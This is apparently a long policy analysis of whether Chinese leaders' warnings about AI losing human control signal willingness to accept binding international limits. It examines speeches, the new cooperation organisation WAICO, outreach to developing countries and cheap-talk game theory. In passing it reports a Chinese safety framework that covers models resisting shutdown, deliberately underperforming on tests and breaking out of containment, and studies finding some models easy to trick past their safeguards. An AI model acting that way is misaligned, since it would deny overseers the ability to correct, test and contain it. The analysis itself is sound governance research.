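The statements on risk overlap more closely than the table can show. When Xi described China's own safeguards to the foreign leaders, he reused the Politburo wording almost unchanged, including the "trends and laws" of AI development and the list of laws, policies, norms and ethical rules. So he does not reserve the general language of risk for foreign audiences. Arcesati adds that Xi had already warned about loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies in general. That was about six months before he gave the warning to foreign guests in Shanghai. Lu notes that Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the keynote.

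Other domestic remarks contain little of this. At his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, Xi called AI "epoch-making" and urged a "whole-of-nation" effort to break technical bottlenecks, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026). His cautions there were about reckless spending by provincial governments and imposing AI tools uniformly.

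The larger difference is that Xi leaves out his aim of winning when he addresses foreigners. This matters more for a halt than the similarity in his remarks on risk, because a cap on AI capabilities near today's frontier could preserve the gaps that he told the Politburo to overcome. However, Xinhua publishes the summaries of his domestic remarks, so they show what the leadership is willing to let outsiders read and may omit franker ambitions and fears.

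### Pause, halt, ban and red line

Xi's 2026 keynote does not contain the Chinese words for pause (暂停), halt (停止), ban (禁止) or red line (红线). It does contain 底线, "bottom line", in a phrase about shoring up the minimum of safety, which the official translators rendered as "the line of security". "Bottom line" is close in meaning to "red line", but Xi did not specify what would fall below it. None of the four terms appears in CSET's translation of the Politburo summary or in the English versions of Ding's answer.

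Li Qiang called for "a red line that must not be crossed" at Davos on 16 January 2024, according to AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024). AFP places the remark in a speech, but Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) highlights a question-and-answer session, so the phrase may not have been in his prepared text.

Of these remarks, Li's comes closest to a limit on development, because he placed the line in the "development" of AI and not only in its use. But he did not say where the line is. Caixin Global's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reports that he also wanted humans to control machines and not the reverse, which would put the line at loss of control. According to Business Recorder, he went on to say that AI should benefit the great majority of mankind and not a small group, which would make the line a matter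 of fairness. Xi did not use the phrase in Shanghai two and a half years later.

This check covers only a few prominent speeches by Chinese leaders. It relies on English versions of Li's and Ding's speeches, so "red line" is presumably a translation of 红线 but could be an interpreter's choice. Xi may also have used any of the four words when speaking to the Politburo, since Xinhua published only a summary. Less prominent speeches may well include another passing mention of a "red line". But Xi is unlikely to have publicly called for a pause in AI development, because the analysts who noticed his first use of "loss of control" would hardly have missed it.

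## The case that the statements show readiness for binding limits

People who take China's warnings seriously usually claim that Beijing cares about AI safety or wants to discuss it. They rarely claim that Beijing would accept a halt, but readers infer that it would.

### How much its advocates claim

In August 2025 TIME published *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an op-ed by Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety firm Concordia AI. Tse disputed the American argument that regulation is pointless because China doesn't care about safety. He quoted Ding's remark about brakes and concluded that Chinese leaders see safety as "a prerequisite" and not a constraint. Much of his evidence concerned domestic measures. China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, and China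 had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. He regretted that the American and Chinese governments had not met to discuss AI's risks since May 2024.

In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse proposed measures including shared red lines, common frameworks for managing risk, and emergency protocols. A red line could become a binding limit if states wrote it into a treaty, but the other two are voluntary norms at most. His colleagues at Concordia are similarly careful. When Beijing and Washington agreed in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue* that the dialogue "could pave the way for more substantive breakthroughs". China Media Project accuses Concordia of amplifying official rhetoric. That may be fair on China's safety record, but Concordia has claimed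 little about a halt, so there is little to discount on that subject.

Academics who favour cooperation also discuss forms of it that fall short of binding limits. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that China is "open to international dialogue". Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, sees a strong shared interest in avoiding risks to humanity's survival. He proposes joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users and more academic collaboration.

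The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for its governance team, sets out an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. MIRI also collects encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo last updated in October. MIRI claims only that these statements show "a willingness to engage on global AI governance" and a desire to coordinate. This is a claim about dialogue, not a prediction that China would sign such an agreement.

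Eight of the memo's thirteen entries come from Chinese officials or state bodies, or from a declaration that China signed. The other five come from scientists, policy scholars and a safety association that they lead, and these five contain all the language about extinction and existential risk. MIRI also quotes Xi's Shanghai speech but omits his objection to overstretching national security. In July, MIRI introduced the same quotation by writing that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". The October version uses only "warned", which is closer to what he said.

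### Warnings from the top, and more specific ones

The strongest part of the case is the speakers' rank. Xi, Li and Ding have all spoken publicly about keeping AI under control.

In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing AI development, and some may take it as the journal's own view.

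A sceptic can reply that high rank shows seriousness more than intent. Defenders can grant this, because at this point they need only seriousness.

The warnings also go back several years. In July 2023, three months before the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He wanted humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Repetition makes it unlikely that any one warning was a slip, but it proves less in China than elsewhere because officials there routinely repeat approved phrases.

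The case gets more support from how specific the warnings have become. In January 2026 Xi told Party officials that AI must not "spiral out of control" and that they should prevent problems with prudence and caution (The Star, *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026). In September the standards body TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. As MIRI quotes it, TC260 sees a trend toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether AI will move beyond human control. The framework also covers reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests or broke out of containment.

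A standards committee has little authority over foreign policy. But the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework a day later when a journalist asked about American calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he also wanted safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". So the diplomats were willing to cite the framework abroad.

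Two accounts of Chinese policy count against putting much weight on these statements. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities still focus mainly on information security and political content, and judged that proposals framed around loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction". Chan wrote in *China is scared of AI* (September 2026) that existential risk is not central to Chinese policymaking. In his account, Chinese companies believe rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree.

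Defenders can point out that the *Qiushi* article came out after Chan wrote, and that official thinking may be changing. But one article in a Party journal can't outweigh what regulators spend their time on, and Asia Society's judgement applies directly to proposals like a halt.

### Why the Party might want a limit

Another argument rests on the Party's interests, so it doesn't require trusting what the Party publishes. According to The Star, China's leaders cannot allow AI to disrupt social stability or the Party's hold over society. An AI system that nobody can direct would be a power in China outside the Party's control, and the Party's leaders could fear that even if they had never read about extinction risk.

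Chan accepts that China's leaders fear for their control but describes different fears: deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. Officials can deal with these through domestic registration, testing and labelling. A party that prizes control would also dislike having foreign inspectors in its data centres.

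The argument is stronger when applied to American AI. Chinese regulators can regulate every laboratory in China but none in California. If an American company lost control of a superintelligent system, the Party could lose everything, and no Chinese regulation would have helped. Only an agreement with the United States could reduce that danger, so the Party's wish for control gives it a reason to accept an international limit, but only if the leadership thinks such an accident is likely enough to plan for.

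The argument based on chips is more contested. Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals, and a country that expects to lose the AI race may prefer that everyone stop. Chan draws the opposite conclusion, because Chinese companies are trying to speed up to narrow the gap.

Either conclusion can be right, depending on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing values building superintelligence first at 100, coming second at 0, and a reliable ceiling on both countries at 40. If it thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 30 and the ceiling is better. At 50%, racing is worth 50 and Beijing should refuse the ceiling. But if Beijing also sees a 10% chance that the race ends in a loss of control, which it values at −100, racing is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, and the ceiling is better again.

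Being behind makes a ceiling attractive to Beijing only if it also doubts that it can catch up or fears where the race leads. Chan's evidence does not help the case on either count, since he considers Chinese models nearly as powerful as the best American ones and finds little sense of imminent danger.

The same numbers help explain a dispute about American export controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects no good faith from Beijing on AI safety, yet he thinks maximum pressure through export controls could "shift Beijing's calculus". In the example, such pressure would lower China's chance of winning. So even a hawk thinks China's willingness to accept limits can change. Several people told Asia Society, however, that the controls can make Chinese AI less safe by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing.

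The last argument is that China keeps asking for international rules while the United States, under Trump, rejects them. A government that feared binding rules would take some risk by asking for them, because an American president might agree and it would have to back out in public. But the risk is small, because China's insistence on consensus would let it block any rule it disliked.

### From concern to a limit

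These arguments make a good case that Chinese officials are concerned about AI risk and a weaker one that China might have an interest in a limit, but they don't show that China would accept one. People overlook this difference when they hear "AI could escape human control" and conclude that the speaker would agree to stop building it. A government with that concern can just as well decide to build AI with better safeguards, as Xi's image of a horse that runs both fast and steadily suggests.

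The argument from concern to accepting a limit also requires that Chinese leaders believe safeguards will not be ready in time, however hard their engineers work. MIRI believes that no one's safeguards will be. Its *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement describes catastrophe as the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods, whoever builds it. A government that agreed would have a strong reason to want a limit, and its position in the race would matter much less. Abecassis, one of the agreement's drafters, compares it to a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent mutual threat. The comparison holds only if both sides consider the threat urgent, and so far there is little evidence that Beijing does.

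jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, even though one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He adds that such views can change quickly.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that the current practice of training models on human feedback would probably not work for superintelligence. He thought it "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible situation, and said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Zeng was not speaking for the state, and the newspaper printed the usual disclaimer. But a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed him and a state newspaper published the interview, so the state evidently permits discussion of slowing down.

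Similar views have appeared even closer to the regulator, in a report published under the name of a forum that the Cyberspace Administration organises. In it, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, led by Zeng and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned of risks to "even human survival" and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence (described in the Concordia newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*). Chinese officials have therefore had every chance to hear the missing premise, but none has adopted it in the speeches and texts examined so far.

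Even Chinese leaders who feared AI's risks might not want a treaty. In its analysis of US-China engagement, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made "within the two countries, not between them", based on each country's national and political interests. On that view, talks are useful because they can make both sides' systems safer and let each government see what the other is doing about safety. China could therefore tighten its own rules a great deal out of real fear without signing a treaty.

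### Conditional willingness

A state can refuse to slow down alone and still accept a limit that also binds its rival. The most plausible form of the case for readiness rests on this conditional willingness. It fits the numbers above, where the ceiling has value to Beijing only because it also holds back the United States. If Beijing expected the United States to cheat, that value would drop well below 40.

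American companies reason in the same way. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. Anthropic therefore said that leading laboratories in several countries would have to pause together, with effective verification. Few people would call that a refusal of all limits, and a Chinese refusal to go first should be read the same way.

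Beijing responded coolly to the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Industry analyst Lian Jye Su told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). In China the calls looked like an attempt to preserve America's lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). These objections concern the terms and who proposed them, so a government could hold both and still accept an equal ceiling. But Su also called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, which weakens the case. A government that sees AI that way might reject any outside limit, even an equal one.

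China's silence about a halt is weak evidence for a similar reason. Washington has not offered one, and a Chinese government ready to accept a halt would gain little by saying so, since that would weaken its bargaining position before talks began. A government opposed to a halt would have no need to say so either, so both would probably keep quiet.

Beijing has not proposed an equal ceiling, which is weak evidence against its readiness for binding limits. It wrote a global initiative and an action plan on AI and founded an international organisation without waiting for Washington, and it could have proposed one as part of any of these without giving up much.

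The theory that China would accept binding limits under the right conditions is hard to disprove, because almost any refusal can be explained as an objection to the terms. Its defenders should therefore say in advance which terms they expect China to accept. A fair test would be an offer from the American government, rather than from companies, with the same limits and inspections for both countries. If Beijing rejected that offer without making a counter-offer, it would be hard to keep believing that it was ready for binding limits.

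## The case that the statements are aimed at the Global South

Xi Jinping announced the 2023 initiative at a summit for Belt and Road partners, and he gave his 2026 keynote before the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. A government that wants developing countries to follow its lead would naturally choose those audiences, while one that wanted the United States to stop building superintelligence would be unlikely to start with them.

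On this reading, the Chinese statements are mainly an offer to developing countries, and the warnings about AI support that offer. Developing countries hear that AI is dangerous, that a few rich countries and companies should not decide alone what to do about it, and that China will give them both a say and the technology. Beijing could gain votes at the United Nations, customers for its companies and wide use of its technical standards in return, without having to limit its own AI.

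### An aim that Beijing states openly

Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that China's AI diplomacy used to rely on exports such as 5G networks and facial recognition, but that Beijing now also wants to shape the rules and institutions. He argues that it hopes developing countries will support a system in which states keep firm control of technology. Part of his evidence is a UN "group of friends" for AI capacity-building, which means helping developing countries obtain AI skills, computing power, data and models. China and Zambia co-chair the group, which has eighty members, counting both countries and UN bodies. Basu expected China to use its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in a similar way, agreeing positions there before taking them to the UN.

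Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's diplomatic bid to lead would "lack traction" without Chinese models. Just before the Shanghai conference opened, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training). Its weights are open, so anyone can download and adapt it, and it costs much less to run than the leading American models. Chatham House has no doubt that Beijing's strategy is to woo developing countries and use their support to help set international norms.

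Veronika Blablová, one of three analysts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), argues that WAICO treats AI safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. The Chinese text of the 2026 chair's statement, which Xinhua published, supports her. It gives capacity-building a "prominent position" (突出位置) in global AI governance and lists the unfair distribution of power (权力分配不公) among the problems to solve. The drafters were thinking about who gets to have AI at least as much as about limits on dangerous systems, but a Western reader who sees "governance" in a Chinese text may think only of the limits.

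Chinese officials openly present WAICO as serving the Global South. At a press conference in June 2026, China's State Council Information Office described it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xi said much the same in July, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. In a programme note from Tsinghua CISS (2026), scholars at a Beijing university welcome WAICO for strengthening the Global South's voice. Even Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service agrees about the audience in *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), though it thinks the aim was to unite those countries around China's vision.

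American policy makes the offer more attractive. Basu notes that the diplomacy in Washington's 2025 AI Action Plan amounts to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. At a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), relaying Reuters. In November, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, 2026). By comparison, Beijing can sound cooperative without promising much.

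Chatham House extends this reading to the warnings themselves, arguing that "human control" in China's context effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Other governments might like that too, since each state would decide what AI may do on its territory. The interpretation is fair for "controllable" but works less well for Xi's warning about loss of control, and Chatham House cites no wording from his speech to support it.

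### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its action plan. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) quotes China's "willingness to offer more Chinese solutions". The proposal had few details, and TNW reports that no country formally announced it would join until July 2026. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries still had not backed the organisation.

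That changed on 16 July 2026, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among them. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their embassies in Beijing, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

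The agreement gives WAICO no power to restrict anyone's AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a detailed legal account by a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Article 2 lists WAICO's purposes: to develop people-centred AI and make it available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to address risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it could not administer a complete halt, which would have to cover military laboratories too.

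The functions in Article 3 are mostly those of a development agency. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, build capacity, support open-source software and cooperate with other organisations. It is also to "align and coordinate" development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This last function is the closest to rule-making, but states can align their rules without forbidding anything. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists standards, interoperability and open source as the main functions.

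WAICO has two organs, a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it fails "after every effort", a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes could carry a decision if nobody abstained. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) In principle, the other members could therefore outvote China, though only on matters within the Council's powers. Beijing conceded less in its 2023 initiative, where it insisted on consensus.

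WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and its Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. Any state can apply to join, and members can leave with a year's notice. The agreement enters into force once three states ratify it. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin with just three members if the other signatories are slow to ratify, though the low threshold also lets China start work early.

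### Who signed and who stayed out

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists all 37 signatories.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
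| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's population and territory, but China accounts for a large part of that population.

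The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan and South Korea did not sign. Neither did India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Singapore, which have serious AI ambitions and would presumably have been welcome to Beijing. India and the Emirates belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies in which China already has strong influence. Thailand did not sign either, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference.

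China is the only WAICO signatory with companies near the frontier of AI, so a WAICO cap on development would restrain Chinese laboratories but not American ones. Even a Chinese government that badly wanted a halt would not try to negotiate one through WAICO. The choice of members is therefore better evidence of WAICO's purpose than the absence of limits in the agreement is of what Beijing would accept from Washington.

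Chatham House describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, though the term doesn't usually include Russia, Belarus or Serbia. Those three countries' participation is more easily explained by their ties to Beijing than by any need for development aid. But Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa also work with Western governments, so they are harder to dismiss as China's friends. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up" for developing countries left behind in AI, and the signatures suggest that a fair number of those countries don't object to China doing so.

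Signing does not mean that a government will follow China's lead, however. Basu found that developing countries wanted to work with China, the European Union and the United States at once, and that many valued human-rights safeguards as well as Chinese technology. He thought they were unlikely to agree with all of Beijing's vision. The July signatures made his remark about the institution out of date, but this judgement still holds, because joining WAICO requires little of a government and commits it to hardly any of that vision. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai also stress the gaps in capability between developing countries. Brazil and Dominica, for example, will want different things from an AI organisation.

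### What China has promised

Xi made three pledges to developing countries in his July speech, Xinhua reported. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It would let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. And it would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

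The training pledge is modest, at 1,000 places a year. That is seven or eight for each country in the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Some of the other pledges may not be new. China opened an AI centre with BRICS in Shanghai in January 2025, according to Basu, and has another with Laos. Blablová suspects that WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries.

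On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. Its measures include better access to computing power, more high-quality data, international open-source communities and training for developing countries, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Later that year, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the group and a shared cloud platform. According to The Daily Jagran, he wanted to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems.

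The open models are probably worth more to these countries than all the training places. Xinhua claims that users have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times. Chatham House, citing a Hong Kong newspaper, gives a figure of nearly one billion for Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the discussion at CEIAS, thinks Beijing wants open models to become the world's default, particularly in countries where price matters more than a small gain in performance. She also points out that no one can charge much for weights that anyone can use, and that Chinese AI companies make almost no visible profit from impressive work. China is therefore giving up revenue to win users abroad, though its companies bear most of the loss and have their own reasons for doing so.

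### Why spreading AI makes a halt harder

Most of the aid would not interfere with a halt, because a country can forecast storms or train its officials with AI far below any ceiling that negotiators are likely to discuss. The exceptions are computing power and open models, which could interfere with one.

Inspectors enforcing a ceiling would have to watch every data centre large enough to train a frontier model. Few countries have such centres now. If China helps build them across Africa, Asia and Latin America, inspectors will have more sites to visit and more governments to persuade, some of which may refuse to let them in.

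Open models create a problem even without new data centres, because developers can build on existing models. Suppose an agreement allows 100 units of computation for training a model, and a public model has already used 80. If a developer downloads it and trains it with another 50, the finished model has used 130 units, but an inspector who looks only at the developer's own data centre will find 50 and no violation. The agreement would have to count the computation behind the downloaded model too, and somebody would have to track which developers had built on which models. Each stronger open model would also raise the starting point for everyone, including people no government is watching.

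The promise of equal rights to develop AI would take longer to conflict with a ceiling on computing power. At first the ceiling would hardly affect most WAICO members, since they would be far below it and could keep catching up for years. But the ceiling would have to fall over time, so it would eventually reach countries that were still catching up, and China would have to explain to them why they should stop.

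Diplomacy also makes it harder for China to accept binding limits. Xi told his guests in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against creating "new historical injustice" in AI. If he then agreed with an American president on what the rest of the world may build, many of those guests would reasonably feel misled, unless they had taken part in the negotiations. The more China establishes itself as the spokesman for countries that want more AI, the more it would lose by supporting limits.

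### Whether a coalition for access could carry rules

A defender of the first reading, on which China is ready for limits, can reasonably reply that an organisation that begins by handing out technology can later help to control it. *China's WAICO Initiative*, from the Turkish research centre ANKASAM, expects that WAICO could become a genuinely multilateral platform as more countries join. Magliveras goes further and imagines it producing legally binding principles, which the UN could hardly ignore. But he cites no article of the agreement that would empower the Council to bind members that disagree.

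Nuclear energy offers a better precedent than either of them mentions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, spreads civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy. States accepted these limits partly because they wanted the technology. A similar bargain for AI could offer generous access below a ceiling in exchange for a ban and inspections above it. Countries with no prospect of building superintelligence soon might consider that a good deal, particularly if it also stopped the leaders from moving further ahead.

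The comparison also shows how far WAICO is from such a role. The atomic agency's founding statute provided for inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both members. WAICO has no inspectors, the United States is not a member, and China has not proposed the bargain. For now, Blablová's hope that WAICO might encourage better safety testing is more realistic. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. Better tests would therefore be useful as those models spread, though they would be a voluntary norm rather than a limit.

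The reply is stronger on whether Beijing's warnings are sincere. Politicians often use real fears to win allies, so courting developing countries does not show that Beijing invented the danger. The warnings are also not a very natural way to court these countries, since a minister who wants data centres and cheap models has little use for a speech about machines escaping human control and might well find it discouraging. Xi also told the Party that AI must not get out of control, six months before he told his foreign guests. The Global South reading explains the pledges, the membership of WAICO and the passages on equal rights very well, but it does not explain why the warnings are there without another motive.

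Beijing's decision on whether foreigners can still download the weights of Chinese models could show how it ranks the two concerns. Chinese agencies have discussed the question with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. Restrictions would make Chinese AI less attractive to the countries Xi has been courting. They would be weak evidence of concern about safety if Beijing imposed them to keep its technology from competitors. But if it held back only the most capable models and gave loss of control as the reason, it would be accepting a real diplomatic loss for the sake of caution.

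## The case that the statements are cheap talk

China would lose users and goodwill abroad if it held back its best open models, but it loses almost nothing by warning that AI might escape human control. Sceptics of the official statements start from that difference. In game theory, a message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be true, but an insincere government can send it as easily as a sincere one, so a listener has difficulty telling them apart.

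The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* comes close to calling the statements cheap talk, though it doesn't use the term. It argues that Beijing's efforts on AI norms serve to promote China as a responsible leader and are "largely self-serving", aimed at catching up in the technology and exporting illiberal values. NIPP, an American defence think tank, describes American and Chinese goals for the world order as "fundamentally at odds", which would give each government good reason to mislead the other.

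The sceptics' best evidence is what China funds and what it requires of companies. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and security, Chinese cities compete to reward AI development, and Beijing's city government runs a voucher programme for computing power. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays the New York Times, reports that no Chinese law requires companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It adds that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. A reader who believes the official warnings therefore has to rely mostly on the statements themselves, though none of this proves that the warnings are insincere.

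### How much a free message can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a receiver can learn from a sender's words alone. The sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, the sender never reports the exact truth if their interests differ. At best, the message reveals which of several ranges the truth falls in.

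In the simplest version of the model, Beijing's readiness to accept binding limits is a number, m, between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only Beijing knows m. Washington chooses a response, y, and wants it to match m. Beijing wants a somewhat warmer response, m + b, because seeming readier could bring looser export controls or more American restraint. The bias, b, measures how far apart their interests are. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between y and the response it wants.

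Suppose b is 0.1 and Washington believes any figure it hears. If Beijing's readiness is 0.5, it would then claim 0.6. Washington can foresee this and subtract 0.1, but then Beijing would claim 0.7, and exact figures soon stop being informative.

Two vague messages, "low" and "high", can survive. Call the cutoff between them c. On hearing "low", Washington does best to respond with the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "high", it responds with the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. Beijing will use the messages honestly only if, when its readiness is exactly c, it likes the two responses equally. The response it wants, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

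c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

That gives c = 0.5 − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. Washington responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". If Beijing's readiness is 0.3, it would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third message would not work with this bias of 0.1. N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias, and for three messages its value is 1.2. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. At 0.25 the cutoff falls to zero, so Beijing would say "high" whatever the truth, and Washington would learn nothing from the statement.

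The "low" message is more informative than the "high" one. "High" covers 70% of the possibilities and raises Washington's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65, while "low" cuts it to 0.15. People should therefore learn more from a statement that makes the speaker look worse than from one that makes the speaker look better. If Beijing wants to seem cooperative, Xi's objection to overstretching national security reveals more about his attitude to a ceiling enforced by export controls than his call for human control does.

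Nobody has measured b, so these numbers only illustrate the logic. The model also always allows an outcome in which words carry no information, however small the bias. If Washington ignores everything Beijing says about AI, Beijing has no reason to choose its words carefully, and Washington's scepticism becomes self-fulfilling.

### Whether Beijing gains by seeming ready

The calculation assumes that Beijing wants to look readier to accept binding limits than it is. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes two situations in which governments misrepresent their positions in opposite directions. In reassurance, a state exaggerates how cooperative it is so that a distrustful rival will not act against it, whereas in coercive bargaining it exaggerates how far apart the two sides are to win better terms.

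China has reasons both to reassure the United States and to show resolve. American export controls are the kind of punishment that makes reassurance worthwhile. Yoder writes that in the early 2000s even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated with American-led institutions, because cooperation helped it avoid containment while its economy grew. American observers could therefore learn little about its aims from its good behaviour. He says Beijing has more recently moved toward bargaining and now advertises its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

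If Beijing also sees limits on AI as something to bargain over, it gains by seeming unworried and reluctant. Its warnings about loss of control would then be more credible, because they go against its interest, and its refusals would be less so. The 2023 initiative and its successors seem better explained as reassurance, because China wrote them for a wide audience when nobody was offering it terms. Its cool response to the American slowdown calls of September 2026 fits bargaining at least as well as reassurance. Sceptics should therefore discount the global initiatives more than China's other statements.

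Even sincere readiness to accept limits may not last. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperative behaviour is a poor guide to its later conduct, because the constraints on it weaken as it gains power. If China trails in AI, it could sincerely want limits on both countries but lose interest once it had caught up.

### How a signal becomes costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their words more believable. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters or others will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment audience costs. Or they can sink costs by paying up front, as a government does when it mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

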